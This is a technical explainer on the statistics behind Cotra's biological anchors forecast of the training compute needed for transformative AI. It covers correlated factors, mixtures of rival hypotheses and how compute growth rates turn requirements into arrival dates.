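Multiplying the factors' medians gives a rough estimate of the medians of the full distributions. The published medians are somewhat higher.

| Band | Median H | Product of the medians | Median in Cotra's report | Median in Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP | 10³² FLOP |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 5 × 10³³ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
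| Long | 1 year | 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁷ FLOP |

The last two columns differ for the short and long bands, probably because of rounding. The bands are 3 orders of magnitude apart, so if the medium median is 3 × 10³⁴, the others should be near 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷. These values are about halfway between powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, so they could round up or down. The formula in Astral Codex Ten's account, H × 10³⁰, gives the same three values.

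That leaves a gap of about 0.8 OOM between the product of the medians and the medians of the full distributions, probably because Cotra's distribution for the brain's processing rate has a long upper tail. The mean of a sum of logarithms equals the sum of their means, but this isn't generally true of medians. When one of the terms is skewed to the right, the median of the sum is usually higher than the sum of the medians.

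### The genome anchor

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a different P. The human genome contains about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, and Cotra took this as the median number of parameters, with about 3 OOM of uncertainty on either side. She kept F at 10¹⁶ and made H log-uniform between one year and 32 years, because evolution needed about a generation to test a genome. At this parameter count the scaling law requires only about 5 × 10⁸ data points. The product of the medians is close to 10³³ FLOP, and her reported median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

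The distribution is narrower than those of the neural network anchors. Cotra's main explanation is that the size of the genome is well established, so P has a range of about 6 OOM instead of the 7.2 it inherits from F in the other anchors. The distribution narrows more because P no longer rises and falls with F. H also covers 1.5 OOM instead of 3.

Her other explanation is that developers have already trained models with about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, so an error in the exponent α should have little effect on the genome anchor's data requirement. The table above supports this if the line pivots near 10¹⁰ parameters, where raising α by 0.2 changes the data requirement by a factor of 1.7 for the genome-sized model and 8 for the brain-sized one. In Finnveden's replica, the explanation fails because the pivot is at 10¹², slightly closer to the brain-sized model than to the genome-sized one. Whether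 α makes the genome anchor narrower therefore depends on where the line pivots, a modelling choice that is easy to miss.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build such a network. Each parameter would have to account for millions of FLOP at every step, far more than the 1 to 100 in existing designs. She also tested the idea on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain. With an ordinary network of 3 × 10⁹ parameters, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million at 2020 prices, which would explain why nobody had done it. If the size of the mouse genome set the data requirement, the cost would be under $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this way, which she counted as substantial evidence against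 the anchor.

### The lifetime and evolution anchors

For the other two hypotheses, Cotra multiplied a biological total by a single factor for how far artificial training might depart from it. For the lifetime anchor, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP and the factor is the inefficiency penalty, both from the earlier worked example. The penalty's distribution has a longer tail on the high side because training might need far more than 1,000 lifetimes' worth of computation. Another reason to expect a penalty is that evolution may have given babies a head start in recognising faces or learning language, which a network would have to acquire during training.

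Cotra removed all the probability below 10²³ FLOP and some of it between 10²³ and 10²⁷, because AlphaStar had already used 10²³ FLOP without being transformative, and some company would probably have paid for a slightly larger training run if that were enough. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, which moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5% each.

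The lifetime anchor also conflicts with the scaling law for data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, 10²⁷ FLOP is enough for 10¹¹ seconds of experience, while a brain-sized model needs about 1.6 × 10¹³ data points. Even at one second per data point, that is less than 1% of the data needed. The anchor could still be right if a much smaller model were enough or if researchers found a far more data-efficient way to train, but Cotra thought both unlikely.

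The evolution total is 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which is about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ ancestral animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a brain like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP/s. Counting large brains as well would not change the order of magnitude much, since today's seven or eight billion people together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

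This multiplier has a median of 1 and the same standard deviation of about 5 OOM, but its longer tail is on the low side, because there are good reasons to think that researchers can do better than natural selection. Populations were larger than the search required, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Cotra estimates that AlphaStar's entire training run used about as much computation as evolution did in a hundredth of a second, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. She still left the median at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for computation she had not counted, such as that needed to evolve the precursors of neurons.

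Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the objections to this number. The highest estimate on their list, 10⁶⁰ FLOP, is for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules, which is surely more detail than natural selection needs. Another assumes that all the energy the Earth receives from the Sun went into computation at the greatest efficiency physics allows, which gives 10⁴⁵. When Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that limit with the efficiency of a real brain or a real body, they got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure. A separate correction adds as much as 6 OOM because evolution may have been unusually lucky on Earth, and we could only find ourselves on a planet where it succeeded. Without the molecular simulation, the estimates range from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴⁷.

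### Which factors contribute the most spread

For each factor, the table's last column gives the width of the 90% range that the compute requirement would have if all the other factors were fixed. The figure for the multipliers ignores their skew, which has little effect on the width.

| Factor | Median | Spread contributed (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the lifetime or evolution total | 1,000 or 1 | 16 |
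| H, across all three bands | 9 hours | 8.1 |
| F | 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second | 7.2 |
| P, through P^α | 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters | 5.8 |
| Data needed at 10¹² parameters | 1.6 × 10¹¹ data points | 4.9 |
| H, within one band | 32 seconds, 9 hours or 1 year | 2.7 |
| α, in Finnveden's replica | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The multipliers are so wide that uncertainty about the biology adds little to the spread of the lifetime and evolution anchors. For the lifetime anchor, combining Carlsmith's 4 orders of magnitude for the brain's processing rate with the multiplier's 16 gives about 17. The processing rate is the factor researchers have studied most carefully, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variance, and nearly all the spread comes from the multiplier, which Cotra set by judgement.

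In the neural network formula, H contributes most to the width of the estimate only if all three bands remain possible. Once a forecaster settles on one band, H contributes less than F, P or the data constant. Counting F and P separately understates the effect of F, because Cotra derived P from it. A model that needs ten times the processing rate also has ten times the parameters, and so needs about six times as much data. With that effect included, F contributes more than H even across all three bands.

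## When the factors depend on one another

The root-sum-of-squares rule assumes independence, which makes the cross-products between the factors' deviations average zero. If two factors tend to be high together and low together, their deviations usually share a sign, so most of the cross-products are positive. Statisticians call the average cross-product the covariance. For a product X of two factors, A and B, the general rule is

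variance of log X = variance of log A + variance of log B + 2 × covariance of log A and log B

A positive covariance widens the distribution of the product and a negative one narrows it. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with two normally distributed quantities whose standard deviations are 2 and 1. Their sum has a variance of 5 if they are independent and 7 if their correlation is 0.5. A simulation of the correlated case with 1,000 trials gave 7.12.

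In the toy version of the lifetime anchor, the brain's processing rate and the inefficiency penalty each had a range of 4 OOM. If both are lognormal, the range of their product depends heavily on the correlation between their logs:

| Correlation | 90% range of the product |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 OOM |
| −0.5 | 4 OOM |
| 0 | 5.7 OOM |
| 0.5 | 6.9 OOM |
| 1 | 8 OOM |

In the first row the two errors always cancel, so the product is known exactly even though neither factor is.

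### One uncertain number that enters twice

The most important dependence in the brain-based estimate is between F, the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P, its parameter count. In a simple feedforward network each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per pass, so doubling the parameters doubles the computation. Cotra therefore derived P from F by lowering it 1.5 OOM. Substituting that into her formula gives

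training FLOP = F × H × K × (F / 10^1.5)^α = H × K × F^(1+α) / 10^(1.5α)

With α at 0.8, the requirement grows as F^1.8. Cotra rounds this, saying that F affects the requirement twice, so a shift of 1 OOM in F moves the requirement by about 2 OOM. If α is 1, as DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments suggest, the requirement moves by exactly 2 OOM.

Suppose the standard deviation of log F is 2 OOM. F contributes 2 OOM directly and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 OOM through the data requirement. Both contributions rise and fall with F, so they add up to a standard deviation of 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 OOM. An analyst who drew F and P independently would add only the variances, 4 and 2.56, leaving out the covariance term of 6.4, and would get a standard deviation of about 2.6 OOM.

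The difference is slightly larger with the 90% range of 7.2 OOM that F has in the full model. F and P together then contribute 13 OOM if they share a draw and 9.2 if they don't. Adding the other uncertainties within one horizon band brings the range for the whole requirement to about 14.2 OOM with a shared draw and 10.9 with separate draws. In a simulation, the choice between shared and separate draws can come down to one line of code. Cotra gives P "the same distribution" as F, moved down by 1.5 OOM. Two factors can have identical distributions and still be independent, but Cotra also describes these two as correlated, which calls for a shared draw.

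In the genome anchor, where P does not depend on F, the two factors together contribute about 8.7 OOM, 4.3 OOM less than in the neural network anchors. If F and P were independent in the neural network anchors too, the gap would be only about 0.6 OOM.

The shared draw also makes research on F more valuable. F accounts for about 83% of the variance within a horizon band, and halving its range would narrow the range of the compute requirement from 14.2 orders of magnitude to 8.7.

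### Correlation that comes from shared ignorance

Two quantities can be correlated in a forecast even if nothing connects them physically. Suppose a reactor has two valves of the same model, and engineers estimate their probability of failure from the same records. Even if one valve's failure has no effect on the other, records that understate the failure probability understate it for both, so a simulation should draw one probability and use it for both valves. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance for the nuclear industry, calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation. The US nuclear regulator's companion guidance calls it epistemic correlation.

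Ignoring the dependence biases the mean as well as the spread. If a valve's failure probability is lognormal with a median of 1 in 1,000 and a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the mean probability that both valves fail is about 4 in a million when each valve's probability is drawn separately, and about 14 in a million when both share one draw.

All the correlations in a compute forecast are between the forecaster's beliefs about the factors, since each factor has a single, unknown true value. To test for dependence, the forecaster can ask whether learning the true value of one factor would change the estimate of another. For example, learning that F was 10¹⁸ should certainly raise the estimate of P.

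### Dependence that narrows the range

The same test shows a strong negative correlation between K and α, since a steeper line through the same training runs must start lower. In Finnveden's replica, the correlation between α and log K is about −0.85. With that correlation, the standard deviation of the data requirement for a brain-sized model is about 1.6 OOM. Drawing K and α independently from the same distributions would raise it to about 4 OOM. This error is larger than the one from separating F and P, and in the opposite direction.

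H and the amount of data may also be negatively dependent, since long-horizon skills may need few examples. Cotra illustrates this with an agent that has to learn to control a complicated body and to discover that walking left for 10,000 time steps earns a reward. Controlling the body is difficult, but feedback comes quickly. The reward for walking left takes 10,000 steps to arrive, but the agent only has to learn to keep going left. If one example in 100,000 concerns the direction, the average horizon is 1.1 steps. If one in 100 does, the average is about 100 steps.

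The small size of the human genome may be a hint that real long-horizon skills are like this. Cotra offers a second reading of the genome anchor, in which researchers train an ordinary network and the genome only limits how many long-horizon examples the network needs. They would mix about 5 × 10⁸ examples with a horizon of about five years into the 1.6 × 10¹³ data points used to train a brain-sized model, which would give an effective horizon of about an hour and a half.

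If longer horizons go with smaller data needs, the range for the compute requirement is narrower. With the horizon H spread evenly across the orders of magnitude from 1 to 10⁹ seconds, the formula gives a 90% range of about 16.1 orders of magnitude. An illustrative correlation of −0.5 between H and the data needed at a given model size would reduce that to about 14.8. The median would probably fall too, because the argument supports lowering the data estimate for long horizons but not raising it for short ones.

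The support for this is weak. Cotra was unsure how well the walking example represents real training, because it is very hard to tell what share of a network's capacity goes to each skill. She also described an opposing view, that 1% or 10% of the data would have to go to long-horizon behaviour, especially learning new skills efficiently. She leaned towards that view at first but ended up very uncertain. As of 2020, researchers had failed to train models that learn unfamiliar video games quickly, which counts against both readings of the genome anchor.

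Larger models may also need fewer examples. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, larger language models reached a given level of performance with less data. Suppose a transformative model has to reach a fixed level of performance, and each tenfold increase in P cuts the data needed by a factor of 1.6. The requirement would then grow as F^0.8 instead of F^1.8, and a standard deviation of 2 OOM in F would contribute only 1.6 OOM.

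The evidence for this effect is good at the sizes researchers have trained, but it concerns a different amount of data from the one in Cotra's formula. A large model needs less data than a small one to match the small one's performance, but more data to reach the performance its own size allows. Cotra's formula bases the model's size on the brain and uses the second amount, which rises with P. A forecaster who prefers the first amount is rejecting her premise that the brain determines how large the model must be. That forecaster should rebuild the formula around a level of performance, because adding a negative correlation to the existing formula would keep the premise.

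### Putting dependence into a simulation

The most direct method is to draw F once per trial of the simulation and calculate P from it. Ferson and colleagues describe a more general version, which replaces one factor with a function of the other plus an independent error. For P, the error could be the 4 OOM of uncertainty in the ratio of computation to parameters, which Cotra left out. The correlation between log F and log P then falls from 1 to about 0.87, but the range they jointly contribute rises only from 13 to 13.3 OOM.

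This method requires understanding the link. Ferson and colleagues give the example of an exploding rocket booster that might start a wildfire. The mass and surface area of the fragments clearly depend on each other, but deriving both from a common cause would mean modelling the explosion first.

Analysts who know that two factors are related, but can't say how, often specify a rank correlation instead. Spearman's rank correlation ranks each factor's values from lowest to highest, then correlates the ranks. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranks, so the rank correlation is the same for the factors and for their logs. Ordinary correlation is a poor measure of how closely factors are related when they span many orders of magnitude. For example, if log F has a standard deviation of 2 OOM, the logs of F and F^0.8 have a correlation of 1, but F and F^0.8 themselves have a correlation of only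 about 0.65.

Ferson and colleagues think Iman and Conover's 1982 method is probably the most widely used. It draws each factor separately, then pairs the draws so that their ranks have roughly the chosen correlation. This leaves each factor's own distribution unchanged.

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. For two factors, C(u, v) is the probability that the first falls in the lowest fraction u of its distribution and the second falls in the lowest fraction v of its own. If the factors are independent, C(u, v) is u × v. With perfect positive dependence it is the smaller of u and v, and with perfect negative dependence it is u + v − 1, or zero if that is negative. The chance that both factors land in their top 5% is 1 in 400 if they are independent, 1 in 20 with perfect positive dependence, and zero with perfect negative dependence.

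The normal copula borrows its dependence from a two-dimensional bell curve. For a rank correlation of 0.8, one trial goes as follows:

1. Convert the rank correlation to an ordinary one for normal variables, which gives 2 × sin(π × 0.8 / 6), or about 0.81.
2. Draw two independent standard normal values, say 1 and −0.5. Keep the first and replace the second with 0.81 × 1 + 0.58 × (−0.5) = 0.52. The 0.58 is √(1 − 0.81²), which keeps the variance at 1.
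3. Convert 1 and 0.52 to percentiles, the 84th and the 70th, and look up those percentiles in the two factors' own distributions.

A rank correlation of 0.8 is compatible with many other copulas, and the choice among them can matter a great deal. Ferson and colleagues show this with two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25. If the numbers are independent, their sum is below 14 about 12% of the time. If they are uncorrelated but possibly dependent, the probability can be anywhere from zero to about 40%, depending on how they depend on each other.

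Correlations also have to be consistent with one another. One factor can't be strongly positively correlated with two others that are strongly negatively correlated with each other, and Ferson and colleagues warn that many simulation programs don't check for this. An analyst could easily make this mistake here by setting H's correlation at −0.5 with P and zero with F. If P is calculated directly from F, H must have the same correlation with both. The earlier example therefore correlated H with the data needed at a given model size, which varies independently of F.

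### When the dependence is unknown

Even when nobody knows how two factors are related, their separate distributions limit the possible distributions of their product. If the log of the first factor is at most x and the log of the second is at most y, the log of the product is at most x + y. Whatever the dependence, the probability that both conditions hold is at least the sum of their separate probabilities minus 1. The highest value of this bound across all pairs x and y with the same total is the lowest possible probability that the log of the product is at most that total. A similar calculation gives the highest possible probability. Ferson and colleagues credit the solution for sums to Makarov in 1981, and note that no tighter limits are possible without further information.

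The next table applies these limits to the toy lifetime anchor, with two lognormal factors of 4 OOM each and the training time fixed. All values are relative to 10²⁷ FLOP, the product of the medians.

| What is known about the dependence | Median of the product | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | +2.8 OOM |
| Perfect positive dependence | 0 | +4.0 OOM |
| Positive, pattern unknown | −1.3 to +1.3 OOM | +1.8 to +4.8 OOM |
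| Nothing | −1.6 to +1.6 OOM | −0.2 to +4.8 OOM |

The 95th percentile can be higher than it is under perfect dependence. This happens, for example, if the top 5% of one factor always coincides with the top 5% of the other, but within that group the highest values of one are paired with the lowest values of the other. Every trial in the group then includes at least one very high value, so even the smallest product in the group is 4.8 OOM above 10²⁷. An ordinary simulation that tries every correlation from −1 to 1 would miss this pattern. Ferson and colleagues list the belief that such a test is sufficient among the common myths of risk analysis.

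In the third row, "positive" is used strictly to mean that, for any pair of thresholds, the two factors are at least as likely to both fall below their thresholds as they would be if independent. This condition raises the lowest possible 95th percentile by 2 OOM but barely affects the highest.

Ferson and colleagues argue that analysts should not assume independence, or any other form of dependence, without grounds for it. In their analysis of a pressure tank, assuming independence gives about a 3.5 in 100,000 chance of rupture each time the tank is used. With no assumptions about dependence, the chance lies between 3 and 14 in 100,000. When they specified most of the relationships and left only one open, the range narrowed to between 3.499 and 3.504 in 100,000.

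For the brain-based estimate, the links between F and P and between K and α are well enough understood to model directly. The limits are more useful for H and the data requirement, whose correlation could be positive or negative.

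## Combining rival hypotheses and choosing how wide to be

The rules for combining factors, whether independent or linked, cover factors that are multiplied together. The brain's processing rate, the horizon length and the data requirement all apply to the same training run, so uncertainty about any of them widens the result. Cotra's six anchors, however, are rival hypotheses about a single number, so multiplying one by another would be meaningless. A forecaster who can't choose between them can form a mixture, which weights each hypothesis's distribution by the probability that the hypothesis is right.

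To simulate a mixture, each trial picks one hypothesis at random, with chances equal to the weights, and then draws that hypothesis's factors. Correlations between draws for different hypotheses don't matter, because each trial uses only one hypothesis. An easy mistake is to draw from all six and average the exponents. With independent draws and the weights and widths given below, this would produce a 90% range of only about 6.6 OOM, narrower than that of any single hypothesis, because high draws from some hypotheses would offset low draws from others.

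The central limit theorem applies to sums, so it gives no reason to expect a mixture to be lognormal. A mixture can have several peaks if its hypotheses are far apart compared with their widths. An equal mixture of two bell curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The short- and long-horizon anchors have medians 7 OOM apart and standard deviations of about 4.3 OOM, so an equal mixture of them has one broad peak. If their standard deviations were 2 OOM, the mixture would have a clear dip in the middle.

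An early version of Cotra's combined estimate, shown in a presentation, had two peaks. Cotra explained in the comments on *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had centred the lifetime anchor in that version on the computation of one human lifetime. The later version uses 1,000 lifetimes and is much smoother, with a modest bump.

### Weighting the hypotheses

Several anchors could be right at once. If a short-horizon training run of 10³¹ FLOP would work, a rerun of evolution at 10⁴¹ FLOP presumably would too. But hypotheses must be mutually exclusive to be weighted against one another, so Cotra asks which anchor best describes the smallest amount of compute that would be enough with 2020 algorithms.

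She starts at the high end, with a 10% probability that the requirement is larger than any anchor predicts. She thinks 25% would be defensible but doesn't see how anyone would defend 50%. The evolution anchor is almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what a developer could reasonably afford in 2020. That gap leaves room for a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of the time. Experts who doubt that machine learning can produce transformative AI are rarely thinking of runs that large, so their doubts are weak evidence about whether one would work.

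She gives an 80% probability that the amount of compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. She considers that anchor a naive default that errs on the conservative side, since it allows for no shortcuts in learning long-horizon skills. She can see how someone might put the probability closer to a third, leaving two-thirds for the evolution anchor or higher requirements, compared with her 20%.

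She acknowledges that she divides up the 80% mostly by intuition. The medium-horizon anchor gets the most weight because the known ways of shortening a horizon could plausibly take 2 or 3 OOM off one that starts at several months, whereas getting down to the short band would take 5 or 6.

| Hypothesis | Cotra's weight | Weight among the six | Median (FLOP) | Standard deviation (OOM) | Share of between-hypothesis variance |
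|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5.6% | 10²⁸ | 5 | 20% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 22.2% | 10³¹ | 4.3 | 23% |
| Genome | 10% | 11.1% | 3 × 10³³ | 3.1 | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 33.3% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 4.3 | 0% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 16.7% | 10³⁸ | 4.3 | 17% |
| Evolution | 10% | 11.1% | 10⁴¹ | 5 | 39% |
| Above all six | 10% | – | – | – | – |

The standard deviations for the neural network and genome anchors come from combining the factor ranges in the earlier sections, with a shared draw for F and P in the neural network anchors. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, the table uses only the 5 OOM of their multipliers, so it slightly understates their width.

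Evidence can change a mixture by reshaping a hypothesis or changing its weight. One commenter complained that Cotra had lowered the probability of low compute requirements because nobody had yet built transformative AI, without also lowering the probability of high ones. He argued that deep learning had gone much better than one would expect if fifteen more orders of magnitude of compute were needed. Cotra replied that the evidence against low requirements rules out particular amounts of compute, so it has to be applied within each hypothesis. She reflected the evidence against high requirements in lower weights for the long-horizon and evolution anchors, because it doesn't single out a few orders of magnitude at the far end.

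Evidence that reshapes a hypothesis should also affect its weight. Ruling out the levels of compute that were already affordable removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. By Bayes' rule, this divides its weight relative to an unaffected anchor by about 1.4. Cotra describes the update as almost a factor of 2, which is slightly too large, but the difference hardly matters for a weight of 5%.

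Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for his *Alignment Newsletter*, chose different weights in the same thread, with 30% on short horizons, 40% on medium and 10% on long. He reasoned that even if a scientist needs a whole working year to produce one data point, that is only 2,000 hours, or about 7 × 10⁶ seconds, near the bottom of the long band. His weights lower the average exponent of the three neural network medians by about 0.6 OOM.

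Shah dropped the genome anchor because he doubted that the usual scaling laws would apply to a model with so few parameters. Dropping a hypothesis from a mixture can widen the estimate, whereas dropping an independent uncertain factor from a product always narrows it. The genome anchor is the narrowest of the six and lies near the middle, so removing it and scaling up Cotra's other weights in proportion widens the 90% range by about 0.7 OOM.

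The last row of the table matters more than these changes. Cotra had no way to estimate how far above the evolution anchor the requirement might be, so she drew an arbitrary "dummy distribution" on her charts to represent that 10%. When calculating dates, she assumes that in this case transformative AI does not arrive this century. The median of the six anchors alone is about 10^34.4 FLOP. Including the 10% raises it to about 10^35.1, and using 25% instead would raise it to about 10^36.7. The full forecast has no 95th percentile because she has no estimate for anything above the 90th. Any finite 90% range for the requirement therefore assumes that one of the six anchors is right.

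### How much of the spread is disagreement

The variance of a mixture has two parts:

total variance = weighted average of the variances within the hypotheses + weighted variance of their centres

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which hypothesis was right, and the second comes from not knowing. With the six weights rescaled to 100% and each hypothesis's median used as its centre, the second part is about 11.9, so the medians alone have a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOM. More than half of that variance comes from the lifetime and evolution anchors, although together they have only a sixth of the weight. Variance grows with the square of distance from the overall mean, so unlikely hypotheses at the extremes can widen a mixture a great deal.

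The average variance within the hypotheses is about 18.8, so the total is about 30.7. This gives a standard deviation of 5.5 OOM and, if the mixture is close to lognormal, a 90% range of 18.2 OOM. Calculating the range directly from the six bell curves gives 18.3 OOM, from about 10^25.7 to 10^44 FLOP. The two ranges nearly match because the anchors overlap so much that the mixture is almost lognormal.

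Most of the spread comes from multiplying wide factors within each hypothesis. If all six anchors had the same median, the 90% range would still be about 14.3 OOM, so the differences between their medians add about 4 OOM. If F and P were drawn separately in the neural network anchors, the full range would be about 16.5 OOM, so the link between them adds 1.7 OOM.

Published descriptions of the spread sound wider because they cover more of the probability. The 22 OOM that Cotra mentioned to Filan would cover about 95% of a lognormal distribution with this variance. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett reads the combined distribution as giving non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. That 26 OOM range contains at least 97% of the probability in the reconstructed mixture.

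The split between the two kinds of variance also depends on what counts as a separate hypothesis. The three neural network anchors differ only in H, so one could merge them into a single anchor whose horizon runs from 1 to 10⁹ seconds, with extra probability in the middle band. The combined distribution would not change, but the share of its variance from disagreement between hypotheses would fall from 39% to 23%.

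### Choosing the total first

The widths within the hypotheses are also mostly judgements, and some are copied from other judgements. Cotra set the 3 OOM on either side of the genome anchor's parameter count to match her uncertainty about how a model's size compares with the brain's. She based the 5 OOM for the lifetime and evolution multipliers on her beliefs about algorithmic progress.

Cotra explained how she set the rest in a reply to a commenter who posts as abergal. Abergal wanted a standard deviation of 3 to 5 OOM for the ratio between a model's processing rate and the brain's, because the brain is much more interconnected than the average neural network of 2020. Cotra found it easier to judge the final spread of the compute requirement. She had aimed for roughly 5 OOM either way, on top of the uncertainty about the biological anchor itself. She then divided that spread between model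 size and scaling behaviour according to which seemed more uncertain, a division she acknowledged was fairly arbitrary.

She didn't say what probability those 5 OOM should cover. In the neural network anchors, the ranges for all factors except the brain's processing rate combine to a 90% range of about 6 OOM either way, close to her target. But in the lifetime and evolution anchors, 5 OOM is the standard deviation, so the 90% range is wider, at more than 8 OOM either way.

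Abergal's proposal would have widened the estimate greatly, because the compute requirement grows with almost the square of F. A standard deviation of 3 OOM for the ratio would widen the 90% range of a single horizon band from 14.2 to about 20 OOM, and one of 5 OOM would widen it to about 31. Even at 20 OOM, the medium-horizon anchor alone would run from about 10^24.5 to 10^44.5 FLOP, a range that includes the medians of all the other anchors.

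Cotra objected that the hypotheses would then lose their separate meanings. A neural network anchor matches the prediction of the lifetime anchor if it gives a lot of weight to tiny models, and that of the evolution anchor if it gives a lot of weight to enormous ones. A forecaster who widens every hypothesis to cover its neighbours, and then weights the neighbours as well, counts the same uncertainty twice.

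If the author chooses the total spread first and then adjusts the parts to fit, the spread is partly an input. The simulation will return something close to the 5 OOM she started with, which is no evidence that 5 was right. Readers also can't learn much from her separate ranges for model size and scaling behaviour, because a different division would have given the same total. Research on one of those factors narrows the estimate only if she lets the total shrink instead of widening the range for the other factor.

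Still, there is a good case for judging the total directly. A forecaster who sets each range separately can easily add a generous margin every time or overlook a link between two factors, and these errors accumulate unnoticed in the product. A total is also easier to compare with evidence. Cotra argued that the models of 2020 should have been nowhere near the abilities of a fruit fly if the true requirement were about 10 OOM above her estimates, and should have matched primates or large birds if it were 10 OOM below. When abergal asked whether this assumed a particular relationship between brain size and training compute, Cotra confirmed that it used her own scaling assumptions. The check is therefore only partly independent, and comparing software with insects is a loose test, but the check is still evidence against a much wider range for the total.

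These choices have stayed in use longer than the forecast itself. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both Tom Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, set the compute requirement using the biological anchors report's method.

### Splitting a factor into parts

Another weakness of setting ranges factor by factor is that the total range depends on how many factors the analyst lists. For example, an analyst might start with a 90% range of 6 OOM for the ratio between a model's processing rate and the brain's, then split the ratio into three independent parts, such as the quality of the model's design, the brain's greater interconnection, and the skills a brain has that a model doesn't need. If the analyst divides the 6 OOM evenly, each part gets 2, and the root-sum-of-squares rule gives a total of only 3.5. If the analyst instead judges each part separately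 and allows 2 OOM either way, each range is 4 OOM wide and the total is 6.9.

| Independent parts | Total if the parts' ranges add up to 6 OOM | Total if each part has a range of 4 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 OOM | 4 OOM |
| 3 | 3.5 OOM | 6.9 OOM |
| 6 | 2.4 OOM | 9.8 OOM |

None of these cases adds any information about the ratio. Three independent parts each need a range of about 3.5 OOM to keep the total at 6 OOM. If the parts always rise and fall together, each needs 2 OOM. Splitting the ratio distorts the estimate unless the analyst chooses ranges and correlations that reproduce the original total, or has new evidence about the parts that justifies changing it.

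The same arithmetic applies to Cotra's 5 OOM either way. If model size and scaling behaviour are independent and contribute equally, each contributes about 3.5 OOM either way. Since the compute requirement grows as F^1.8, F can then vary by only about 2 OOM either way. If model size accounts for all 5 OOM, F can vary by 2.8 OOM. The neural network anchors have the same spread in both cases, but the genome anchor's spread changes because its parameter count doesn't depend on F. An arbitrary choice about how to divide the uncertainty in the neural network anchors therefore changes the width of the genome anchor.

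Mixtures have a similar problem, because equal weights depend on how the hypotheses are counted. A forecaster with no preference among them might give the neural network anchor 25% if it counts as one hypothesis alongside the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors, but 50% if it counts as three, one for each horizon band. Cotra avoided this by judging the weights directly, and gave the three bands 65% between them. The problem returns whenever someone adds an anchor. An intern at Open Philanthropy later added one for the view that a scaled-up GPT-3, with the same horizon length, would be transformative. The short-horizon anchor already covers much of that view, so the new anchor's weight should mostly come from that anchor.

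## Dates when the growth of compute is a fixed number

To turn an 18-OOM range of compute requirements into a range of dates, a forecaster needs a growth rate for effective compute. The simplest choice is a single fixed number. Suppose effective compute is 10^E FLOP today and grows by g OOM a year, so that after t years it is 10^(E + gt). If the requirement is 10^R, developers reach it when E + gt = R. Call the gap between R and E today D. The time to the crossing is then

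t = D / g.

With g fixed, each percentile of D converts directly into the same percentile of t. The median gap gives the median date, and a standard deviation of σ OOM becomes σ/g years. The distribution also keeps its shape, so if the requirement is lognormal, D and the arrival date are both normally distributed, and the mean date equals the median date.

In his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data since 2020 show 10.7-fold growth. The 3.6 figure may overstate what they expected. Alexander gives the same number for the growth of physical compute alone in Epoch AI's data, and John Crox, whose 2025 recalculation he relies on, puts growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold a year.

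| Growth in effective compute | g (OOM a year) | Time to close a 10-OOM gap | A 3-OOM standard deviation, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.40 | 25 years | 7.5 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 0.56 | 18 years | 5.4 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 1.03 | 9.7 years | 2.9 |

Faster growth in compute makes the arrival dates earlier and narrows their range. Raising g from 0.56 to 1.03 makes the range about half as wide, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about how much compute is required.

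Part of the requirement distribution may lie below today's effective compute, which makes t negative and puts the crossing in the past. If nobody has built the system, the forecaster should remove most of that probability, as Cotra did. If the growth rate is known but changes over time, the forecaster has to compare the requirement with each year's effective compute instead of dividing by g.

### Cotra's growth inputs

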